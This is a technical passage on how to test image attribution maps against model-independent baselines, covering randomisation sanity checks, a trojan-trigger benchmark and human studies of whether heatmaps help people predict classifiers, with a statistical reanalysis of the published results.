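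The third possibility is that the map happens to cover what the model uses. Suppose participants must judge whether each of ten classifiers relies on the object or the background, and eight of the classifiers rely on the object. Participants who trust a blob that always covers the object will get eight answers right, but they would get only five right if the classifiers were evenly split.

Testers can partly separate these effects by using more than one baseline. A random map may make people try harder, but it doesn't direct them anywhere useful. A box around the object may also make them try harder, and it shows them where to look. If the random map raises scores as much as the box does, the improvement probably didn't come from attention to the object.

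The equation does not hold for every baseline in the table, because predictions on other pictures and shuffled maps both contain information about the model. If a classifier always relies on the bottom left corner, where a photographer's watermark appears, all of its maps will highlight that corner. People would then identify the watermark just as often with shuffled maps as with the real ones, even though the real maps are informative.

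### Matching the baseline to the real maps

A raw edge map consists of thin lines over the whole picture, and a Grad-CAM map is a soft patch. If people do better with Grad-CAM, it could be because a patch is easier to read than a tangle of lines. Matching removes this explanation, and for most attribution methods it takes four steps:

1. Give the baseline the same resolution. For Grad-CAM, average the edge map over a grid of 14 by 14 cells and stretch it to full size with the same software that stretched the real map.
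2. Apply any blur that the real maps received.
3. Match the values. Rank the pixels of both maps from lowest to highest, then give each pixel of the baseline the value of the pixel with the same rank in the real map. Both maps will then have equally large areas of every colour.
4. Use the same colours and transparency, and describe both kinds of map to participants in the same words.

The third step reintroduces a little information about the model. A real map might be more spread out when the classifier is unsure, and a baseline with the same values would be too. Matching the baseline to the average distribution of values over all pictures avoids this.

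Some methods fix the area themselves. Extremal Perturbation, which Nguyen and colleagues tested alongside Grad-CAM, searches for the set of pixels of a given size that gives the class its highest score. They added up the masks for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the picture and smoothed the edges with a kernel 9% as wide as the picture's shorter side. An edge map can go through the same procedure, which means keeping the strongest 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of its pixels, adding up the four masks and smoothing the result.

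Mismatches between the baseline and the real maps can distort the result in either direction. A baseline that covers 60% of the picture will nearly always include the object but won't direct anyone to it, which makes the real maps look better than they are. A baseline that covers much less of the picture than the real maps may look better only because it hides less of what people need to see. The usual colour scheme shows low values in blue, so a blank map tints the whole picture blue and is not quite the same as the no-explanation condition.

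Some attribution methods show evidence for a class in one colour and evidence against it in another, but edge strength is never negative, so a baseline made from edges would show only one colour. The tester can either show only the positive part of the real maps or give patches of the baseline random signs in the same proportion as in the real maps. Showing only the positive part changes the explanation under test, so the results apply only to that version.

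### Edge maps and randomised networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* contains the best-known comparison between attribution maps and an edge detector. It shows the two side by side for three photographs and an image classifier called Inception v3. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants looked most like the edge detector's output. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient as usual but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back from the output to the pixels. The researchers also devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the classifier at all, neither of which involves human participants.

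The model parameter randomisation test destroys what the network has learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output (17 blocks for Inception v3). It computes a new attribution map after each step. If the maps stay the same, they can't help anyone debug the network, because a network that has learned nothing would produce them too.

In the data randomisation test, the researchers compared the maps of a network trained on random labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The first network had memorised more than 95% of the random labels.

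| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more broken up |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Outline of the object stays visible, signs change | Outline of the object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still marks most of the object |

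Why would a network with random weights produce edges? *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* works this out for a tiny network, which slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $w$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge some are 1 and others are 0, and the gradient differs from that of the surroundings. The edge shows up whatever the weights are. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

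Integrated Gradients keeps the outline for a different reason. It multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the picture and the reference input, so the result still contains the picture even if the gradient is pure noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this on Inception by leaving out the multiplication. After they randomised about three layers, the maps made without it looked random, while the maps made with it still showed the object. They used only a handful of pictures, but the effect follows from the formula. They recommend looking at maps both with and without the multiplication.

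In a study with people, a map from a randomised network is a different baseline for each attribution method. With Guided Backpropagation, participants would see almost the same picture in both conditions, so the study could not find a difference between them. With Integrated Gradients, they would see a noisy copy of the object, and with Grad-CAM, a patch that may be in the wrong place.

### Disputes over the randomisation tests

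The tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and critics have objected more to the measures used than to the idea of the tests. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by several of the same researchers, reported that networks with random weights give maps very similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about*, tracing the paper's result for that method to two choices in the analysis.

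The workshop paper compared maps of handwritten digits by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank all pixels in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. About 80% of the pixels in these pictures are black. With a black reference input, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the model's weights. Two maps that share these zeros have a rank correlation close to 1 even if their other scores are random. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4.

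The workshop paper had also ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later reported correlations with and without signs, and it too found that the correlations with signs dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the model's weights, but a person may not notice. Many heatmaps show the size of a score but not its sign, so the maps of a trained and an untrained network look alike. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, and they agree that more work is needed to find out how viewers interpret the difference. A tester should compute similarity on the maps exactly as participants will see them.

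Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised a more general problem. A popular measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the expected covariance is zero and the index is close to its minimum. The test counts low similarity as success, so an attribution method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Real gradient maps are noisy, and this helps them to pass.

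Binder and colleagues also argue that faithful maps should not change completely when a network's layers are randomised. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

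In an occlusion test on 1,000 pictures, Guided Backpropagation scored well above gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that Binder and some of his co-authors invented, also scored well above those two. Occlusion tests have their own weakness, the choice of filler, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on them. That argument is enough to support the main recommendation, which is to use the randomisation test to check whether the weights affect a map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

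Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing. Gradient methods did worse under this version, as expected. But the largest gap between any two methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the differences.

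Their other version does without a similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map after randomisation, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the attribution values, which is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are evenly spread. None of the ten attribution methods tested produced maps as disordered as random scores after randomisation, and no method was best on every network and dataset.

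Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can also decide whether a method passes. Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity can't support that conclusion, because random noise would produce it too.

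### A blank map against sixteen attribution methods

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, compared attribution maps with an edge detector and a blank map on pictures for which they knew the right answer. They further trained a ResNet-50 classifier on data in which about 1 in 3,000 pictures had a small patch pasted in and a false label. The classifier learned, for instance, to answer "bullfrog" when a picture contained a certain smiley face. Such a planted trigger is called a trojan. The other patches showed a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch fooled the classifier on at least 85% of the pictures it was meant for.

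The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures with triggers. Each resulting map had values between −1 and 1, and the correct map was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. A program, not human judges, scored each map by its average absolute difference from the correct map over all pixels. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most almost always lost to the blank map. Occlusion was the only method that often beat the blank map.

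The blank map owes its good score to the size of the trigger. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, which is 8.2% of the area. A blank map is wrong by 1 on the trigger and by 0 elsewhere, so its average error is only 0.082. For any other map, let $b$ be the average score on the trigger and $a$ the average absolute score elsewhere. Its error is

$$0.082\,(1-b) + 0.918\,a$$

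This is below 0.082 only if $b$ is more than about 11 times as large as $a$. A map with scores of 0.5 on the smiley face and 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.087, which is worse than the blank map's. If the trigger covered 4% of the picture, the blank map's error would be 0.04, and another map would have a lower error only if its scores were more than 24 times as high on the trigger as elsewhere.

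But the blank map is also easy to beat. Casper and colleagues point out that a map highlighting only one pixel of the trigger has a slightly smaller error. A map's average pixel error comes mainly from faint scores spread over a large background, which a person would hardly notice.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers replaced the pixel error with the correlation between each map and the correct one, and added a second network. A blank map's values don't vary, so it has no correlation with anything. That left the edge detector as the only baseline, and it now did much better. Only occlusion beat it consistently, though five other methods, including LIME and gradient saliency, were modestly better on average. The edge detector had probably done badly on pixel error because it gives high scores to edges all over the picture.

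The map with 0.5 on the smiley face and 0.05 elsewhere would have a correlation of 1, even though its pixel error is higher than a blank map's. People would find the smiley face at once by looking at this map, but could not find it from a blank one.

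## A worked test: learning to predict a classifier from its heatmaps

Colin and colleagues compared attribution maps with no explanation and with maps made without the classifier, a control they found missing from earlier studies. They published every group's accuracy after each round of training, so readers can recompute the results and check the conclusions, including the claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

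### The procedure

The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. The study had three scenarios, each with its own classifier and two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The training pictures were biased, and the network learned to classify by the background (snow or grass) and not by the animal. Participants who work this out have found a bias.
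- **Leaves.** The network told apart two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, whose leaves have similar shapes. It seems to have used the veins or the edge of the leaf. Participants who work this out have learned an expert's trick.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses these two species. Participants had to work out why.

Each scenario had eight groups of about 30 people. One group saw no explanation and one saw the control. Each of the other six saw maps from a different method: gradient saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or occlusion.

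1. Everyone practised on pictures of cats, learned how to use maps to work out a classifier's rule, and took a quiz on the instructions.
2. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions. All groups except the no-explanation group also saw a map for each picture.
3. They predicted the classifier's output on seven new pictures, without maps. They could still look back at the five training pictures.
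4. They went through steps 2 and 3 twice more with new pictures, which makes 15 training and 21 test pictures in total.

The control was a bottom-up saliency map, which marks whatever stands out from its surroundings. If people try harder simply because they see a heatmap, the control should raise their accuracy too.

The analyses cover 242, 240 and 241 people, 723 in all, so the screening apparently removed more than a third of the participants. Removing people who failed the practice session or the quiz doesn't bias the comparison, because they left before the researchers split the rest into groups. But the catch trials came after the split, so if one kind of map made people more likely to fail a catch trial, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

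### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues measure usefulness as a ratio. For $K$ training pictures,

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ pictures with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after the same } K \text{ pictures without explanations}}$$

Here $K$ is 5, 10 or 15. A score above 1 means the explanations helped. Overall Utility is defined as the area under the Utility-$K$ curve, but the published scores match a simpler calculation, which divides a group's average accuracy over the three rounds by that of the no-explanation group.

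For huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, and the no-explanation group scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The averages are 82.5% and 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's Utility is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

The ratio is hard to compare across scenarios because its range depends on how well people do without explanations. On huskies, guessing would score 50 / 61.6 = 0.81 and perfect answers 100 / 61.6 = 1.62. On leaves, people reached 75.2% without explanations, so the highest possible Utility is 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on huskies. All the scores in a scenario also share one denominator, so if the 30 people in the no-explanation group happened to be unusually good, every explanation would look worse than it is. Differences in percentage points also depend on that group, but they are easier to read.

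### Results in the three scenarios

The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three rounds, with the published Utility in brackets.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1) | 75.2% (1) | 59.9% (1) |
| Control | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Gradient saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
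| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |

On huskies and wolves, all six explanation groups scored higher than the no-explanation group. The difference was statistically significant for Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). After five training pictures, the Grad-CAM group was already more accurate than the no-explanation group ever became.

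On leaves, gradient saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) were significantly better than no explanation. Gradient saliency had been among the weakest methods on huskies. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes. Snow covers a large area, which a coarse Grad-CAM patch shows well but a raw gradient map breaks into specks. Leaf veins are too thin for Grad-CAM or occlusion to pick out. This explanation fits the scores, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the scores.

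No method helped on the foxes. Only the gradient saliency group did as well as the no-explanation group, but an analysis of variance showed no significant differences among the eight groups.

### Measuring the gains against the control

The table gives each method's gain over no explanation and over the control, in percentage points.

| Method | Huskies, over none | Huskies, over control | Leaves, over none | Leaves, over control | Foxes, over none | Foxes, over control |
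|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +23.9 | +7.4 | +5.9 | −6.3 | −2.5 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +16.4 | +7.4 | +5.9 | −4.5 | −0.7 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +15.4 | +9.8 | +8.3 | −4.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | +12.6 | +8.3 | +6.7 | −1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gradient times input | +4.1 | +7.1 | +4.5 | +2.9 | −3.2 | +0.6 |
| Gradient saliency | +4.0 | +7.0 | +9.6 | +8.0 | +0.1 | +3.9 |

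Colin and colleagues report significance tests only against the no-explanation group. But their groups were all about the same size, so within one scenario a gap of a given size is about equally significant whichever two groups are compared.

On huskies, a gap of 12.4 points was enough, but 9.5 was not. Compared with the control, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad pass easily, and Integrated Gradients, with a gap of 12.6 points, probably passes too. The main result therefore holds under the new comparison and looks slightly stronger.

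The results for the leaves are less clear. A gap of 8.3 points was significant there, and one of 7.4 was not. SmoothGrad leads the control by 8.3 points, gradient saliency by 8.0 and Integrated Gradients by 6.7, so the first two are close to the threshold and the third is below it. At most two methods would be significant against the control, compared with three against the no-explanation group, although the control group scored only 1.6 points higher than the no-explanation group.

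The choice of task probably explains part of the large gain on huskies. The network used the background, but people naturally look at the dog, and a map of whatever stands out in the picture will often mark the dog too. Only a map that depends on the network is likely to draw attention to the snow, so a model-independent explanation had little chance of helping.

### Is a wrong explanation worse than none?

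Colin and colleagues conclude from the control group's scores that "giving a wrong explanation is worse than giving no explanations at all". The control group scored lower than the no-explanation group on huskies (by 3.0 points) and foxes (by 3.8), but higher on leaves (by 1.6). They report no significance test for this comparison in any scenario.

The drop on foxes also comes almost entirely from one round. The control group was 1.9 points ahead of the no-explanation group after five training pictures, 3.0 behind after ten and 10.3 behind after fifteen. Each group gave only 210 answers per round, so chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points about once in thirty comparisons. The study contains nine such comparisons between these two groups.

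How large a difference could the whole experiment have detected? Thirty people with 21 answers each give 630 answers per group. If about 60% are right, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{630}} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. To have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error (the two 2.8s are a coincidence). That comes to nearly 8 points, about twice the drop on foxes.

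This calculation is optimistic because it treats all 630 answers as independent, when some people are better at the task than others. The paper does not report the spread of individual scores, but its analysis of variance allows an estimate, because the F statistic compares the spread between group averages, which are known, with the spread within groups. By this estimate, the standard deviation of individual scores was about 14 points for huskies (F = 9.19), 10 for leaves (F = 4.29) and 11 for foxes (F = 1.26). For huskies, luck on 21 questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The smallest difference that the husky experiment could reliably detect was therefore about 10 points.

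With these standard deviations, the 95% confidence intervals for the control's effect are roughly −10 to +4 points on huskies, −3 to +6 on leaves and −9 to +2 on foxes. All three include both zero and a harmful effect of a few points. The data fit the claim about as well as they fit no effect.

The number of people needed in each group follows from the same rule. If $s$ is the standard deviation of individual scores and $d$ is the difference to detect,

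$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference of 3 points on huskies, with $s$ = 14, takes about 340 people per group. Detecting a difference of 4 points on foxes, with $s$ = 11, takes about 120. At $1.40 a person, the two husky groups would cost a little under $1,000, plus fees and the cost of people who fail the screening. A tester with that budget should also use more pictures. If everyone sees the same 21 test pictures, adding people makes the result more precise for those pictures but does little to show whether it holds for others.

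"Wrong" is also too strong a word for the control. A bottom-up saliency map can mislead people or not, depending on which parts of the image the network uses. With the huskies, it may have drawn people's attention away from the snow. The practice session could have made this worse, since people had just learned from it that heatmaps reveal a classifier's rule. With the leaves, a map that marks conspicuous parts of the leaf might do no harm.

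The claim also should not single out maps that ignore the model. On foxes, the groups with Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all scored below the control group. If the control group's drop of 3.8 points is evidence of harm, then Grad-CAM's drop of 6.3 points is evidence of greater harm.

Baer and colleagues found that partly wrong heatmaps lowered accuracy, but their experiment can't settle the question either, because all four groups saw heatmaps. It shows that a wrong explanation can be worse than a right one, but not that it can be worse than none.

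### Where the network looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why the maps failed on foxes.

The researchers checked whether the fox maps were unfaithful, using the deletion metric and two similar ones, and found nothing unusual. Across the scenarios where maps helped, methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so.

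The complexity of the maps could not explain the failure either. The researchers measured complexity by the size of each map after JPEG compression, since simpler images compress to smaller files. On huskies, the simplest maps were the most useful, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

The third reason, which they favour, is that an attribution map shows which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map marks a fox's ears, people still can't tell whether the network responds to their width, their colour or how pointed they are. With huskies and wolves, the location is enough, because anyone can see that one highlighted patch is snow and another is grass.

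To test this, the researchers cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and measured how similar one class's patches looked to the other's. They used LPIPS, which compares images by a neural network's responses to them and agrees fairly well with human judgements. A higher score means the patches look more alike.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
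| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

The husky column supports the account well. From top to bottom the patches become more alike, and the Utility scores fall in the same order, from 1.34 to 1.06. The foxes also have higher similarity scores than the huskies for every method.

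Colin and colleagues also suggest that attribution maps stop being useful above a certain similarity. The leaves results are evidence against this, because Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 there, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. The strong overall correlation they report is based on 18 points, but these come from only three pairs of classes, which differ in much more than the similarity of their patches.

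If the missing information is what the network sees, explanations that supply it should help on the foxes. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CRAFT*, using the same protocol. The CRAFT method cuts training pictures into crops, finds recurring patterns in the network's responses to them, and treats each pattern as a concept. Participants see example crops for the most important concepts (perhaps snow or a pointed ear) and heatmaps showing where each concept appears in a picture. The researchers also tested CRAFT without the heatmaps, and ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments into concepts.

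CRAFT did very well on huskies, where participants predicted 94.5% of the outputs correctly and its Utility was 1.53. On leaves it scored 1.15, slightly more than any attribution method. On foxes, all three concept-based explanations did worse than the control, which scored 0.94. CRAFT scored 0.87, CRAFT without heatmaps 0.88, and ACE 0.78. The ACE group's average accuracy was 47%, worse than guessing.

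This fits poorly with the "where, not what" account, but does not refute it. People shown a crop of an ear must still work out which property of the ear matters, and someone who can't tell a kit fox's ear from a red fox's will learn little from the crop. Fel and colleagues say only that the scenario needs more work.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on both studies, also considers whether the problem may lie in the classifier. If a network relies on features that people do not use, even a good explanation of it will be hard to follow. One remedy is to train networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do.

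The fox task may also have been impossible. The researchers chose foxes because the network got so many of them wrong, and its mistakes may not follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. An oracle explanation would help to test this. For huskies, it could point to the snow, but nobody knows what it would have to show for foxes. Without an oracle explanation, the fox results can't show whether the maps failed or no explanation could have succeeded.

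### Later uses of the protocol

Fel and colleagues' no-explanation and control scores are identical to the original ones, so they apparently compared new participants with the old groups. The design allows this and it saves money, but the old and new participants took part at different times, without random assignment to groups. If the later participants were more attentive or were screened more strictly, CRAFT would look better than it is. Its lead of more than 30 points on huskies is hard to explain this way, but its 1.3-point lead over gradient saliency on leaves could easily come from such differences.

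In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recruited new groups of participants for every condition. The method finds the few internal features of a network that are enough to produce its prediction. For each feature, it then looks for a region of the picture that switches the feature off when blurred. Participants see these regions as boxes. Of the 531 people recruited on the website Prolific, 465 passed the screening. Groups had between 18 and 45 members. The leaf pictures were no longer available, so the study used pictures of otters and beavers instead.

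The table shows the Utility scores from both studies.

| Study and explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves, or otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues: control (original scores) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Fel and colleagues: ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Fel and colleagues: CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Fel and colleagues: CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Geng and colleagues: control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
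| Geng and colleagues: ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Geng and colleagues: CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Geng and colleagues: VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

On huskies, VisionLogic did significantly better than all four other conditions, with 85.3% against 63.0% for the control. On otters and beavers, it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not than the control or the condition without explanations. People without explanations already reached 89%, which left little room for improvement. On foxes, none of the explanations helped, again.

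The most striking change is in CRAFT's score on huskies, which fell from 1.53 to 0.89, or from 94.5% to 60.5% in accuracy. Geng and colleagues showed every method's concepts as boxes so that differences in presentation would not affect the comparison. This may have removed much of what made CRAFT helpful, namely the example crops and the heatmaps. They also adapted the sets of pictures. Because the two studies disagree so sharply, a Utility score should count as a result for one explanation in one format on one set of pictures, not as a property of the method.

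Geng and colleagues' controls scored below no explanation in all three scenarios, by 5.2, 0.2 and 6.0 points. None of these differences was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With five groups there are ten pairs, and the correction multiplies each p-value by ten. For foxes the corrected value was 0.138, so the uncorrected one was about 0.014. In a study planned to make only this comparison, it would have counted as significant. (The overall test for foxes just missed significance, with p = 0.058.)

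Across the six comparisons from the two studies, weighted by precision, the controls scored 2.6 points below no explanation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points to almost zero. In the three original comparisons alone, the difference is 1.2 points and the interval easily includes zero. The newer data therefore make the claim about wrong explanations more believable, but two details weaken this evidence. First, Geng and colleagues describe their control as bottom-up saliency but cite Simonyan and colleagues' paper on gradient saliency. If they used gradient maps, their control depended on the network and was not a control in the original sense. Second, participants without explanations correctly predicted 86% of the fox outputs, compared with 60% in the original study. They could probably do so by recognising the species, which suggests that the pictures were no longer split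 equally between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

Geng and colleagues also question the original analysis of variance, which assumes that scores within each group follow a bell curve. The scores in their own study did not, because many people came close to 100%, so they used rank-based tests instead. The original husky and fox scores were further from 100%, so the problem is probably smaller there.

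*ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with a language model. The model is given a description of the task and examples of the classifier's predictions, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts the classifier's outputs on new examples. This makes it affordable to collect far more answers than the original study's 630 per group, but it adds a new way to score well without using the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends *ConSim*, warns that language models can bypass the explanations and tries to force the models to use them. A control explanation is as necessary with a language model as with people, and adding one costs little.

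## How well explanations that ignore the model have scored with images

A heatmap made without the classifier can score as well as real heatmaps either because both help people more than no explanation does, which means people can get the benefit without any information about the classifier, or because neither does. It can also score higher, either because it helps people or because the real heatmaps make them perform worse. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues produced something close to each of these results, depending on the images and on how often the classifier was right.

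### Judging a classifier's labels

Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labelled pictures correctly. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of them everyday objects. The others saw Stanford Dogs, an ImageNet subset of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, from Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation or the salient-object detector PoolNet, and a fifth saw the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class. Each group had 30 to 35 people per dataset, and each person's score came from 30 pictures.

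The researchers described all three kinds of heatmap in the same words, telling participants that the classifier had chosen its label because of the regions in red (the appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reproduces the training screen). This was false for PoolNet's maps, but the identical wording kept the instructions from favouring the real heatmaps. The comparison covers only fairly smooth heatmaps, because the researchers dropped gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study found their maps too noisy to be useful.

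For each set, the test used 150 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had got wrong, and 150 adversarial pictures, which the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, far more than in normal use. To estimate how people would do on normal photographs, the researchers left out the adversarial pictures and sorted the rest into six bins, by whether the label was right and how confident the classifier was. They then calculated

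$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{b=1}^{6} r_b\, a_b$$

where $a_b$ is people's accuracy on bin $b$ and $r_b$ is how common such pictures are in the original set. The table gives average accuracy on the test pictures and on this normal mix, using the same formula for the groups whose totals the paper does not state in its text.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet, test pictures | ImageNet, normal mix | Dogs, test pictures | Dogs, normal mix |
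|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 84.79% | 61.71% | 76.45% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 88.77% | 60.56% | 79.78% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 87.97% | 56.67% | 76.03% |
| Score and salient-object map | 72.06% | 86.95% | 61.67% | 75.05% |
| Score and three nearest pictures | 76.08% | 88.22% | 57.20% | 82.88% |
| *Always accepting the label* | 33.3% | 77.7% | 33.3% | 82.5% |

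### Ties at the level of no explanation

On the ImageNet test images, all three groups that saw heatmaps scored within 1.5 points of the group that saw only the confidence score. The differences among the three heatmap groups were not statistically significant either. The Grad-CAM group scored half a point higher than the salient-object group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.4 to +4.4 points, calculated from the published standard deviations.

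Grad-CAM did not measurably help people on these pictures, so this result can't show that its usefulness comes from marking the main object. The experiment could have missed a small gain, since the interval for Grad-CAM's effect compared with the confidence score alone extends about 4 points on either side of zero.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran into the same difficulty in *Are visual explanations useful?*, where people instead guessed ages from photographs of faces. Their experiment included deliberately poor maps as well as real ones, but Nguyen and colleagues report that even heatmaps from Integrated Gradients did not significantly improve people's guesses. When real maps don't help, comparing them with poor ones can still reveal harm, but it cannot show that faithful maps are useful.

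The many results with no effect in Müller's review suggest that this situation is common. Of the 68 studies she reviewed, 21 had no condition without explanations. If a control had tied with the real maps in one of those studies, researchers could not have told whether both had helped or neither had.

### How much of the gain on normal photographs the control matched

On the normal mix of ImageNet photographs, every kind of heatmap did better than the confidence score alone. Grad-CAM gained 4.0 points and Extremal Perturbation gained 3.2. The salient-object map, which is made without the classifier, gained 2.2 points, a little over half of Grad-CAM's gain and about two-thirds of Extremal Perturbation's.

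These fractions rest on very few answers. About 68% of normal ImageNet photographs fall into one bin, the pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a confidence of at least 80%. People's accuracy on this bin dominates the weighted total. The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

| What people saw | Correct, confident labels wrongly rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 8 of 103 | 7.8% |
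| Grad-CAM | 2 of 101 | 2.0% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 3 of 105 | 2.9% |
| Salient-object map | 5 of 116 | 4.3% |
| Three nearest pictures | 4 of 119 | 3.4% |

Nearly all of Grad-CAM's 4-point gain comes from the difference between 8 mistakes and 2. If three people in the first group had been a little less sceptical, the gain would have been half as large. Even if one treats every answer as independent, the interval is about −0.4 to +8.3 points for Grad-CAM's gain and about −1.7 to +5.4 points for its lead over the salient-object map, so the control could have matched all of the gain or none of it.

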